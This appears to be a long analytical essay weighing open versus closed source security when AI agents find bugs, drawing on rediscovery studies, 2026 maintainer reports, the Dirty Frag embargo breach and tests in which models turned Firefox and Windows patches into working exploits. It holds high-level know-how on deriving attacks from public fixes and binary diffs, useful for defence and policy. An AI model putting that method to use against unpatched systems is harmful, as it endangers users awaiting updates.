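Agents still find many flaws without seeing the source code. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex against 104 small web applications, giving it only a web address for each. Each application contained a planted flaw that gave access to a secret string. Codex solved 67% of the tasks with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 run cost about $70 in total. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit than the earlier models, but it would have solved 89 of the tasks within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents each.

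Some kinds of flaw can be found with little need for the source code. For example, a customer can discover the invoice error described earlier just by changing the number. GPT-5.5 solved all 15 tasks involving this kind of mistake in both of its runs.

Such tasks make attacks look easier than they are on a real service. Every application was designed to be breakable, and the collection is public, so the models may have seen how the puzzles work. The applications also had no defenders, whereas Cal.com can watch for probes and block them, as Google can with Gmail. This advantage comes from hosting the software, so an open-source service such as Discourse's has it too. Closing the code adds to it by forcing attackers to make more of their attempts where the operator can see them.

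Dhakal and colleagues didn't test the agents with access to the source code. Their applications would be a poor way to measure λ anyway, because an agent that already solves 92% of the tasks without the source can improve by at most eight percentage points with it.

The attacks on servers in Zhang and colleagues' test come closer to a comparison of attacks with and without source. The agents succeeded in 10 of 60 server tests without source and 14 of 60 with it, a bigger relative gain than in attacks from the victim's phone, where successes rose from 26 to 27 of 65. But two of the four extra successes were against ownCloud, a file-sharing program. In both, the agents used a flaw that had been public since 2023, and its catalogue number appears in their records. One of these agents had looked the flaw up online, which the agents without source could not do. Excluding ownCloud, the agents succeeded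 10 times without source and 12 times with it.

The agents also seem to have received the source code of the Android app, not of its server. They could have downloaded the server's code, which is also public, but the test doesn't show how much an agent gains from being given the complete server source, which is what matters for a service like Cal.com.

### What λ could be

The ranges below are judgements drawn from these tests, and a good experiment could easily move them.

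| Software | What the attacker has | Plausible λ |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts and code that runs in the browser | Readable code | About 1 |
| Android apps | A binary that keeps much of its structure | 1 to 3 |
| C and C++ programs with symbols, such as Windows | A binary with names | 1 to 5 |
| C and C++ programs without symbols | A binary without names | 1 to 10 |
| Hosted services, flaws visible from outside | Responses to requests | 1 to 3 |
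| Hosted services, flaws hidden in server code | Responses to requests | 2 upwards, with no clear limit |

For Android apps, the success rates suggest a λ only slightly above 1, but it could be higher given the distinct flaws and the models' possible memory of the code. For binaries with symbols, the upper end comes from the estimate of 3 to 5 that Anderson cited, which predates AI agents. The lower end is based on Zheng and colleagues' equal totals and the success of agents on Windows. Losing symbols doubled Sol's work overall, so the upper end is twice as high for programs without them. The lower end stays at 1 because, outside the file-handling code, Sol found about as many flaws without symbols as with them.

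The protection from hiding source code varies most for hosted services. An attacker can change an invoice number as easily without the source as with it. Without the source, an outsider could take years to find the forgotten administrator's page, and the operator may notice the guessing first. No single λ describes a service with both kinds of flaw, and the attacker will start with the easy kind. Schneier similarly says that attackers generally won't have any code to analyse when an AI writes software for one organisation.

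These ranges support Discourse's position for installed software and Cal.com's for hosted services. If a downloadable program has a λ of 2 and publication attracts no extra attackers, publishing the source makes the program safer when it more than doubles effective testing. A popular project with few paid developers could manage that. For server code with a λ of 10 or 20, publication would have to increase effective testing by a factor of more than 10 or 20 to make the code safer.

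Discourse is unusual because communities can install its forum software on their own servers. The program is written in Ruby, which normally ships as readable text, so Discourse would have to stop handing out the program to hide the code. Most of Cal.com's customers don't have a copy of its program.

When flaws are cheap to find, a given λ provides less protection. In the main comparison, a $4,318 search by Sol found 46 flaws in Windows that were still unfixed nine months later. Four of them might have let an attacker run code or gain privileges, which works out to about $1,080 per severe flaw. If λ for Windows were 5, the same search with source code would have cost about $216 per severe flaw. Secrecy would then add about $860 per severe flaw, which might deter a teenager but not a criminal group or a government. The search would still take five times as long, which would matter to an attacker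 who wants hundreds of flaws or needs one before the vendor fixes it.

Secrecy can also end suddenly through a leak, which is one reason Discourse gives for calling it brittle. A leak is worst for a vendor that has relied on secrecy instead of testing. In the earlier invented example with a λ of 5, attackers faced a search of 150,000 hours against the closed vendor whose staff had done 10,000 hours of testing. If its source leaked, that would fall to 30,000 hours, compared with 170,000 had it published the code and attracted volunteers. For the vendor that had added 300,000 hours of automated auditing, the search would fall from 1,650,000 hours to 330,000, so that vendor would still be safer after a leak than the first vendor was before one.

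## Do defenders repair flaws before attackers find the same ones?

An audit makes a program safer only if someone repairs the flaws it reveals. Even then, repairing them helps little if attackers would never have found the same flaws. Security researchers argued about this long before AI agents could search code.

### Rescorla's case against looking

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can be discovered. If a friendly researcher finds it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers then use the flaw against everyone who hasn't installed the fix, causing damage C_pub. If attackers find it first, they exploit it privately until somebody notices, causing damage C_priv. The vendor then publishes a fix, and the public attacks follow anyway.

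A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet avoids both costs, unless an attacker finds it too. If p is the chance of that, publishing reduces the expected damage only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Suppose the public attacks would cost $10 million and the private ones $2 million. Publishing is then worthwhile only if attackers had at least an 83% chance of finding the flaw themselves.

Rescorla thought the true chance of rediscovery was far lower, because a large program has so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one. If searchers were using up the supply, they should find fewer flaws as a program ages. He saw no clear slowdown in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, using a method he knew exaggerated any decline, the supply still took about two and a half years to fall by half.

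Rescorla argued that even if attackers would eventually find every flaw, damage in several years' time matters less than damage today. His estimates imply that, for finding and publishing flaws to be worthwhile, a flaw attackers find first must do at least 12% more damage than one a researcher publishes if people discount the future by 3% a year, and 52% more if they discount it by 12%. He doubted that the difference was so large, since attackers who use a flaw widely tend to get caught.

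He had no measure of how hard people were searching, and he called his data "in quite bad shape". He also assumed that people find flaws in random order. He noted that if everyone found them in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw a researcher kept quiet about. AI auditing casts the most doubt on the assumption of random order, because many people now search with the same few models.

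### Ozment's reply

Andy Ozment answered in 2005 with cleaner data from OpenBSD, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He traced 39 flaws that were already in version 2.2 and were found over the next 30 months. He tried ten statistical models on the monthly counts. Two fitted acceptably, and both implied that the number of undiscovered flaws was shrinking, with about four left by one estimate and about eleven by the other. His later study with Schechter covered more years and found a slower decline.

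Ozment studied rediscovery using Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 flaws. He confirmed that 14 of these (7.7%) each had at least two independent reporters before the patch came out. The true figure was probably higher, since Microsoft didn't always credit every finder.

The 7.7% figure is more serious if it covers a short period. Ozment estimated that Microsoft usually took less than three months to write a patch. If other people found 7.7% of the remaining flaws every three months, they would find 62% within three years. That is a serious risk for an unrepaired flaw, though lower than the 83% in the example above. The 7.7% also comes from friendly finders, and attackers may search in different places.

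*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) ties the value of a vulnerability report to the chance that attackers would have exploited the flaw before another friendly finder reported it. The Belfer Center's *Taking Stock* (2017) found little academic work on rediscovery, where different people independently find the same flaw, although governments needed an estimate of how often it happens to decide whether to disclose the flaws they knew about.

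### What maintainers saw in 2026

The Linux kernel's private security list received two or three reports a week around 2024. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct, according to kernel developer Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison, 2026). Tarreau added that about once a day, two people now reported the same bug, which had never happened before.

Other projects had the same experience. On a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026), Clemens Lang of Red Hat described several independent groups that used language models and reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), a developer of Samba, which lets Linux machines share files with Windows ones, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Samba receives more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. He added that the invalid reports were so far "all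 invalid in their own ways", which suggests that models produce matching reports more often when the flaw is real.

The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page now tells people to treat bugs they find with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. But it asks them not to publish the input that triggers the bug. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called private handling of these reports a waste of time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Reporters on a private list can't see what others have already sent, so maintainers spent their time pointing people to fixes that were weeks old.

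Duplicate reports don't prove that the models search in similar ways. If a hundred people search independently and each has a 2% chance of finding a certain bug, there is about a 60% chance that at least two will find it. A maintainer has reason to worry in either case, since attackers may be among the hundred. But whether the searchers use similar methods matters for a little-used library that only one attacker and one defender examine.

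### Do different models find the same flaws?

Experiments can separate the effect of having more searchers from the effect of searchers using similar methods. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three other models on six flaws that Anthropic had linked to Mythos Preview or that they could attribute to it with high confidence. They gave each model the file containing the flaw and three attempts to find each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none.

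The FreeBSD flaw was the easiest to find. GPT-5.5 found it every time and Claude found it once. No model found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw or the FFmpeg flaw that depends on a video frame with an abnormal number of pieces. The models usually flagged some other suspicious code in the same file. Six of their 53 candidates matched the target flaw.

This seems to support Rescorla's argument, but the test was small and gave the models little time. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes and 30 tool calls, while Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs. David and Gervais also call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they give belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker with a late-2026 model would find.

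Different searchers are much more likely to find the same flaw when it is easy to find. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that the security company AISLE had already found with its own AI system. With four passes over each flaw, the best model found 65. When the models first received a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten and 11 by none. Most of the 21 were in websites written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in C.

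The researchers, who work for AISLE, told each model which files to examine, so the models' findings would overlap less in an open search. The flaws were also public and may have been in some models' training data. Even so, a model that found a flaw usually found it in only some of its four passes.

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested a broader search. They had ten models search the January 2025 code of 20 open-source projects, and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The bugs were of all kinds, in languages that prevent most memory errors, so the figures may differ for vulnerabilities.

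No model found more than 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, but a panel of AI judges, which mostly agreed with a human grader, considered about 85% of the models' findings real. These findings differed from the bugs that maintainers fixed. The models reported more faulty calculations and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed cases that the program should have handled but didn't. Even within the same type of bug, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with each other 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' list.

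Different models' findings also overlapped. Paina and colleagues ran Luna nine times and compared the results with what other models found. Another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that all nine had missed. Paina and colleagues describe the findings as a stable core that appears in nearly every run, plus an endless supply of rare ones.

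Rescorla's p is high for flaws in a program's core and low for the rest. This reconciles the duplicate reports that maintainers receive with the Windows kernel test, in which the models tended to find different flaws. Rearranging his condition shows how harmful private attacks must be, compared with public ones, before publishing a fix does more good than harm.

| Chance of rediscovery | Where the figure comes from | Private attacks must cost at least |
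|---|---|---|
| 5% | Bugs that no Luna run found (Paina and colleagues) | 19 times the public ones |
| 7.7% | Microsoft flaws, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | 12 times |
| 33% | Samba, 2026 (Bagnall) | Twice |
| 87% | Bugs that all nine Luna runs found (Paina and colleagues) | 0.15 times |

None of these figures measures attackers, and they cover different periods and kinds of bug, so the last column is only a guide. But the gap between 19 and 0.15 is large enough that even sizable errors would not close it. Rescorla's advice to leave a flaw alone no longer works for flaws that any current model will find, though it might still work for one that took a thousand runs to find.

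Attackers can look for rare flaws that defenders are less likely to find. A spy agency that wants secret access to a system for years has good reason to avoid bugs that many researchers will soon report. It can search for rarer ones by using unusual prompts, its own model or more computing power. Common flaws are more suitable for an attacker who plans to exploit them immediately.

### Why overlap makes delay more costly

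When attackers and defenders find the same flaws, each repair is more likely to remove one an attacker would have used. But attackers are also more likely to already know about the flaws that defenders have found and not yet fixed, so quick repair matters more.

Suppose defenders have found 1,000 flaws and attackers are searching the same code at a steady rate. If attackers find 7.7% of the flaws every 90 days, as Ozment's figure might suggest, they will have found six after a week and 77 after 90 days. If they find a third every 90 days, they will have found 31 after a week and 333 after 90 days. Repairing all the flaws in a week rather than 90 days would therefore keep 71 of them from the attackers in the first case and 302 in the second.

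Some Linux developers conclude that embargoes on AI-found flaws have lost their purpose. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* reports that a second discovery led to the early disclosure of a flaw that could give an ordinary user full control of the system. Greg Dahlman, a developer, objected that AI has made finding and reporting bugs much easier than patching them, and that shorter embargoes won't change that. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, agreed.

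Bagnall also thinks affected projects should keep coordinating fixes so that they all release their patches at the same time, because language models make it easier to build an attack from a published patch. Samba was carrying on "more or less as before".

### Between the report and the update

In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with its models. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. That share understates their work if many reports were recent or the ledger lags behind the fixes. Even so, the repair backlog is large, and the main delay in these projects evidently now comes after flaws are found.

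According to the security company SRLabs, after someone finds a flaw in an open-source project, the maintainers must accept the report, merge a fix and release it. Everyone who builds on the project must then adopt that release. Each of these steps can take longer than finding the flaw.

A maintainer has to reproduce the problem and check that nobody has already reported it before accepting a report. The repair may be a single line, as in FreeBSD, but someone must check that it removes the cause and doesn't break programs that relied on the old behaviour. OpenBSD's developers claimed that a proper fix usually took about an hour. Ozment found that Microsoft took 758 days to patch one flaw, and thought that testing for commercial customers explained much of the difference from OpenBSD.

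Administrators also delay some fixes. Bagnall has colleagues who seem to work full-time on planning upgrades of OpenStack, the software that runs some companies' cloud servers, while curl updates automatically on their own workstations.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) splits the cost of finding and fixing flaws into stages: generating suspected flaws, checking them, proving their impact, preparing a fix, and getting it reviewed and released. The table applies a simplified version, without the proof of impact, to 1,000 suspected flaws, half of them real. The hours are invented and priced at $150 each.

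| Stage | Work | Cost | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate suspected flaws | $20 of model use each | $20,000 | Finder |
| Check them | 1 hour each | $150,000 | Finder, or maintainers if the finder doesn't bother |
| Write patches and tests | 4 hours per real flaw | $300,000 | Either |
| Review and release | 4 hours per real flaw | $300,000 | Maintainers |

Each of the 500 repairs costs $1,540, of which only $40 is for the model. A finder who sends unchecked reports spends $20,000 and leaves the maintainers with $750,000 of work.

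GitHub and Microsoft have tried to spare maintainers the work of checking findings. In a pilot, they reduced thousands of findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, or about 16 per project. A small team could handle that many, but the pilot's success will depend on how many of the 99 reports lead to a fix.

Maintainers also have to decide which bugs to ignore. Paina and colleagues estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs their agents reported would still be unfixed after ten years at the rate maintainers were fixing bugs. Most of those bugs are harmless enough to leave unfixed, but a maintainer can't know which ones without reading the reports.

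### What happened to bug bounties

Bug bounties were designed when the skill of finding flaws was scarce. Google's programmes paid out more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40% more than the year before, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Once a model can produce hundreds of reports, a cash reward attracts more of them than anyone can read.

The maintainers of curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports to discourage worthless AI submissions. They also left HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports, and accepted reports through GitHub and email instead. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* notes that they returned to HackerOne a month later because the alternatives worked less well, but they didn't restore the rewards. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, expected the best researchers to keep reporting anyway. The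 reports curl receives have since improved, which is consistent with his expectation, though the models also got better. Google and Discourse have paused bounties too.

Some of this weakens the case for openness. In the condition m > λ × n, new testers raise m only if the flaws they find get repaired. An open project with one overworked maintainer could attract a thousand AI-assisted volunteers and still have an m close to 1. If duplicates and false reports take up time the maintainer used to spend on fixes, m could even fall below 1.

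Torvalds told researchers to send a patch with each flaw they report, so that they contribute something beyond the AI's output. A bounty programme that followed this advice would pay for accepted repairs instead of reports.

### What automatic patching can do

AI systems are already fairly good at writing patches. The finalists in DARPA's challenge patched about four-fifths of the planted flaws they found, and OpenAI's system wrote patches for the Linux flaws it identified. In the invented example above, free patches would cut the cost of a repair from $1,540 to $940, which saves far more than free discovery would.

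Most of the remaining work is review, which is harder to automate. A patch can pass every test and still remove a feature someone needs, or block one route to a flaw while leaving another open. People make these mistakes too. Using one of his two models of OpenBSD, Ozment estimated that every hundred fixes introduced about 15 new faults. If AI-written patches were equally unreliable, repairing the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's system exploited would introduce about 140 new faults, although many might be harmless.

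A maintainer who merges a bad patch also has to deal with the problems it causes. Under a policy from April 2026, Linux accepts AI-generated code, but the person who submits it is legally responsible for every line. Kroah-Hartman, for example, uses an AI tool on a desktop computer to find bugs, then writes the fixes and submits them publicly under his own name.

Installing patches automatically may do more for security than writing them automatically. In Rescorla's condition, automatic installation lowers C_pub, because attackers find fewer unpatched machines once a fix is out. If C_pub in the earlier example fell from $10 million to $1 million and C_priv stayed at $2 million, publishing would become worthwhile once the chance of rediscovery passed 33%, instead of 83%. Rescorla made this point too, but warned that a fast worm could still do great damage before the updates arrived. Browsers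 and phones mostly update themselves already, but factory equipment and hospital systems often can't, because their owners have to schedule a shutdown and test the new version first.

### Who pays for the repairs

Companies that sell models pay for much of the searching because a long list of famous bugs is excellent advertising. A maintainer who merges a fix in an obscure library gets much less attention. The library's users benefit from the fix, but each can leave the others to pay for it, as they could before AI.

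Money and staff visibly help projects repair flaws. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Mythos Preview had identified 271 of the bugs fixed in version 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as highly severe. Firefox is open source, but its paid engineers already had systems for removing duplicate reports, testing patches and shipping updates to every user. Employers also pay many developers to work on Linux, and the project was able to bring in more people when reports piled up.

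A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings can't keep up with reports that arrive at machine speed. Pesoli and colleagues expect the strain to be worst in open source because funding and review time don't grow with the number of reports. The cheapest remedy may be for the companies that run the audits to pay for checked reports with tested patches, and for some of the maintainers' time. OpenSSL benefited from such funding, but received it only after the Heartbleed vulnerability.

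### How closed vendors compare

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the number of fixes, according to Krebs on Security. A company can order its engineers to stop adding features and fix a backlog of flaws, and Microsoft can send the fixes to most Windows machines in one monthly update. Few open projects can direct their developers or update their users' machines this way.

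The 1,400 fixes cover everything Microsoft sells, so the total isn't directly comparable to Firefox's 423. It also doesn't show how many known flaws Microsoft hasn't fixed. Anyone can count the unfixed entries in Anthropic's ledger, but a closed vendor keeps its backlog private.

Vendors of closed-source software can also patch flaws without announcing them, and Rescorla noted in 2004 that this might avoid some of the public attacks that make disclosure harmful. But he mentioned persistent rumours that attackers examined binary patches to learn what had changed, and he was unsure whether a vendor could prevent that.

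Firefox repairs flaws more like Microsoft than like a neglected open-source library, because Firefox and Microsoft both have staff, testing systems and a direct channel to their users. These resources seem to matter more for repair than whether outsiders can read the code, much as Schryen found when he compared patching records in 2011.

### What is known of the harm

By mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%, according to the technology news site Clubic.

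The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited stayed at 1.4% while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws doubled too. On these figures, attackers used about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. If AI had only added obscure bugs that no attacker wanted, the share would have halved.

The number of exploited flaws could double without doubling the number of victims. A criminal group with ten members, for example, can switch to newer flaws and still break into the same number of companies. Attackers also get in without exploiting flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, which found that 20% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities, 22% with stolen or abused passwords and 16% with phishing. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, put exploitation at 33% of the cases where it could identify the cause.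 Both reports predate Mythos Preview, so they give a baseline for measuring its effect.

The 1.4% is also provisional, because attackers had ten months to use a flaw recorded in January but only days to use one recorded in November. A flaw also counts as exploited only after someone notices an attack and works out which flaw it used. The flaws that anyone else's audit is least likely to find are therefore mostly missing from both numbers. These include flaws known only to a spy who used them undetected, and logic errors that thieves exploit in one company's private web service, which seldom get a public record.

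## Does a public fix tell attackers where the flaw is?

An open project that repairs a flaw usually publishes the new code before users can install it. The fix for Copy Fail, for example, was public for four weeks before anyone announced the flaw. Anyone who understood the fix in that time could have attacked machines whose owners did not know that installing it was urgent.

### What a change reveals

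A public fix can reveal where a flaw is and what kind it is, even if its description doesn't mention the flaw. Suppose programmers add one line to a website's code to check that an invoice belongs to the customer asking for it, and describe the change as "tidy up invoice page". Anyone who reads the line can tell that the old version lacked this check, so customers of any site still running that version can open one another's invoices. Programmers often also add a test to make sure the error doesn't come back, and the test may contain an input that triggers it.

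Linux developers have long fixed security flaws in public without drawing attention to them. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) calls this the "bugs are bugs" culture. This approach never worked perfectly, but a busy project accepts so many changes that outsiders often overlooked the security fixes until users had the update.

AI removes this cover by reducing the number of changes an attacker has to examine. Suppose, for illustration, that a project accepts 1,000 changes a week and ten of them repair vulnerabilities. A specialist who spends an hour on each change needs 1,000 hours to find all ten. A model that flags 90% of the security fixes and 5% of the other changes would flag about 59 changes, including nine of the fixes. If an agent can examine a change for $20, checking all 59 costs about $1,200.

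As jefftk points out, reading changes is also more productive when more of them are security fixes. If AI auditing raised the number of fixes from ten to 100, the same model would flag 135 changes, and 90 of them would be actual fixes.

### From a fix to a working attack

An attacker who has located a flaw still has to build an exploit, which used to take weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

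In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and, for more than half of those, built attacks that gave an ordinary user full control. One attack took half a day and cost under $1,000. Some of these flaws may have been described in the model's training data, but the team doubts this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated attacks on new flaws. The two attacks they describe in detail need a permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

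Two larger tests followed in May. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview received the patches for 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and used 21 of the flaws to take control of V8. No other model succeeded with any of them in the same set-up. In the other test, which covered 898 flaws in many programs, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within two hours, against 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some security defences were switched off in that test, and the models started from a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, so the result is little evidence of how well they can develop exploits from patches.

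In June Xiao and colleagues measured the whole path from patch to attack, on an open program and a closed one.

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| What Mythos Preview received | Changes to the source code | Binaries from before and after the update, with a short advisory |
| Patches | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
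| Flaws it turned into working attacks | 8 | 8 |

The first working Firefox attack took just under an hour. Mozilla published the fix for that flaw 18 days before releasing the repaired version of Firefox, and the median delay for the 18 patches was 19 days.

The model's task was easier than a real attacker's in two ways. Xiao and colleagues gave it only security fixes, so it didn't have to pick them out from ordinary changes. It also attacked only the JavaScript engine, while an attack on the full browser would also have to escape the sandbox. But the researchers removed the tests that Mozilla's programmers had written for each fix, and those tests would have made the work easier.

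Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but this gave only temporary protection. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, later built browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

### Dirty Frag

Copy Fail inspired the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws in Linux, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. He found one in the code that encrypts network traffic and another in the code for the AFS network file system, and named the pair Dirty Frag.

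Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that Kim told the kernel maintainers about the danger privately on 29 and 30 April, but sent patches to the network developers' mailing list, which anyone can read. The encryption fix entered the developers' public code on 5 May. On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to a private list for Linux distributions, which were to keep them secret until 12 May.

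That same day, someone outside the embargo published an exploit for the encryption flaw. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a post to a public mailing list, SiCk (2026) explained that the exploit came from the public fix, not a leak. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, had publicly remarked that the fix looked like Copy Fail. SiCk read the change, recognised what the old code allowed and built the exploit, without knowing that an embargo existed until 12 May. SiCk apologised to Kim but called such work standard practice once a security fix is public.

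SiCk could speak for only one of the exploits in circulation, so someone else may still have leaked the details. James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, replied under the same title that the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

The distributions then agreed that Kim should publish everything, including the AFS flaw. On 8 May, Kroah-Hartman reported in *Dirty Frag* (Greg KH, 2026) that the latest stable kernels fixed the encryption flaw but no released kernel yet fixed the AFS one. One person's reading of a fix had therefore led to the publication of another flaw, which users couldn't yet repair.

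The five-day embargo was very short by the usual standards, but it began two days after the fix became public, so a shorter one would have failed too. SiCk's message doesn't mention AI, so the case mainly shows what a skilled reader can do with a hint. jefftk later showed the encryption fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three recognised it from the full entry. From the changed lines alone, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, GPT's was probably yes and Claude's was probably no. He ran each model once and included no harmless changes, so the test doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

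The hurried fix may have introduced another flaw. In an exchange that includes Schaumann's (2026) *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, Kim said that the 5 May fix had accidentally opened another way to take control, which stayed open for about nine days. Schaumann pointed out that the new flaw's finders also listed older versions as vulnerable, which would mean the fix didn't introduce it.

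### Rumours and forgotten fixes

Attackers may be able to use a fix before it is released. According to Willison (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that his website began receiving probes for a type of flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a security patch for discussion. He would have considered a release within a week or two reasonable. Madhavapeddy took the probes as a sign that automated programs monitor public repositories. However, scanners send such probes to websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence.

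More worryingly, Madhavapeddy also said that his own agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, 2026). He knows OCaml far better than most attackers do, which may have helped. But if a rough description is enough, a project can't even warn its users to expect an important update without helping attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his remedy as faster patching and releases.

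Some fixes never reach a release. Most projects develop new features in a main version of the code and maintain one or more released versions separately. A developer who fixes a flaw in the main version has to copy the fix into each released version that still has the flaw, a step called backporting. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes searching public projects for fixes that nobody had backported. He says his results run into the thousands, including serious flaws in well-known projects. He doesn't break them down by severity, so the number of dangerous ones could be much smaller.

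Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were repairing a vulnerability. The public record of the change often cited a security advisory number, which made the most severe cases easy to find. Maintainers have to remember which old versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features first. Some had set up a label that would automatically trigger copying the fix to those versions, but then forgot to apply it.

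A missing backport is more useful to attackers than an ordinary n-day because no update exists for the affected version, so even users who install every update remain vulnerable. Maintainers could use the same search to find their own missing backports. It is one of the easier audits a project can run, since somebody has already found the flaw and written the fix.

### Comparing binaries

A closed vendor can also forget to copy a fix from one version to another, but outsiders can't look through its main code for the fix. They also can't see a fix before it ships. Once it ships, they can compare the updated program with the old one.

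Kim and colleagues automated this comparison with a system called WinDiffer, which they built to establish when Microsoft had fixed the flaws in their Windows test. It matches the functions in the binaries from before and after each security update to see which ones changed. An update changes many functions for reasons unrelated to security, so a language model picks out the likely fixes, mainly from the functions' names and the extent of the changes. An agent then compares the old and new versions to work out what the old one did wrong, what harm that could cause and whether an attacker could reach the flaw on a normally configured machine. The researchers check each of the agent's reports by hand.

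WinDiffer recovered 228 fixed vulnerabilities from eleven Windows components, 48 of them in the file system that Windows uses by default. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many fixes it missed, but the 228 it found show that shipping a fix only as a binary doesn't keep the flaw secret.

WinDiffer only explains flaws, but Xiao and colleagues also had Mythos Preview build attacks on them. It triggered 18 of the 21 Windows flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It also completed eight attacks that each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per attack. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, triggered 15 flaws but completed no attack.

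Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these and built a complete attack on one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. An administrator who uses such ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be relying on how hard the flaws are for people to exploit.

Windows may be easier to study this way than most closed products, because Microsoft publishes function names and a short notice about each flaw. A vendor that publishes neither would slow attackers down, perhaps by a factor of about two if the earlier result for removing symbols applies here. But when the work takes hours, doubling that time doesn't give customers much longer to install the fix.

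Closed software avoids the delay between a public fix and its release. Attackers could read Mozilla's fixes about 19 days before users could install them, while Microsoft's customers can start installing an update as soon as attackers can examine it. After that, how long users of either company's software remain exposed depends on how quickly they update. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

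### Services that update themselves

The owner of a hosted service can avoid both delays. Google can repair Gmail on its own servers, and every user has the new version immediately. Attackers never get the old and new binaries to compare. They may notice that a request no longer works, but by then the flaw is fixed for every account.

An open-source hosted service can do almost the same by installing the fix on its own servers before publishing it. Discourse could protect the communities it hosts by keeping the fix private for a few hours while it updates their servers. Communities that run the forum software on their own machines would still have to install the fix quickly once it was published.

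Most hosted services contain open-source libraries. When a library's developers publish a fix, attackers can try the flaw against every service that uses the library, whether or not the service's own code is public. Closing a service's code hides only the fixes made to the closed parts. Cal.com has a similar problem with Cal.diy, because if someone fixes a flaw in the public code that the hosted service shares, the fix could show attackers how to get into the service.

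### What the remedies cost

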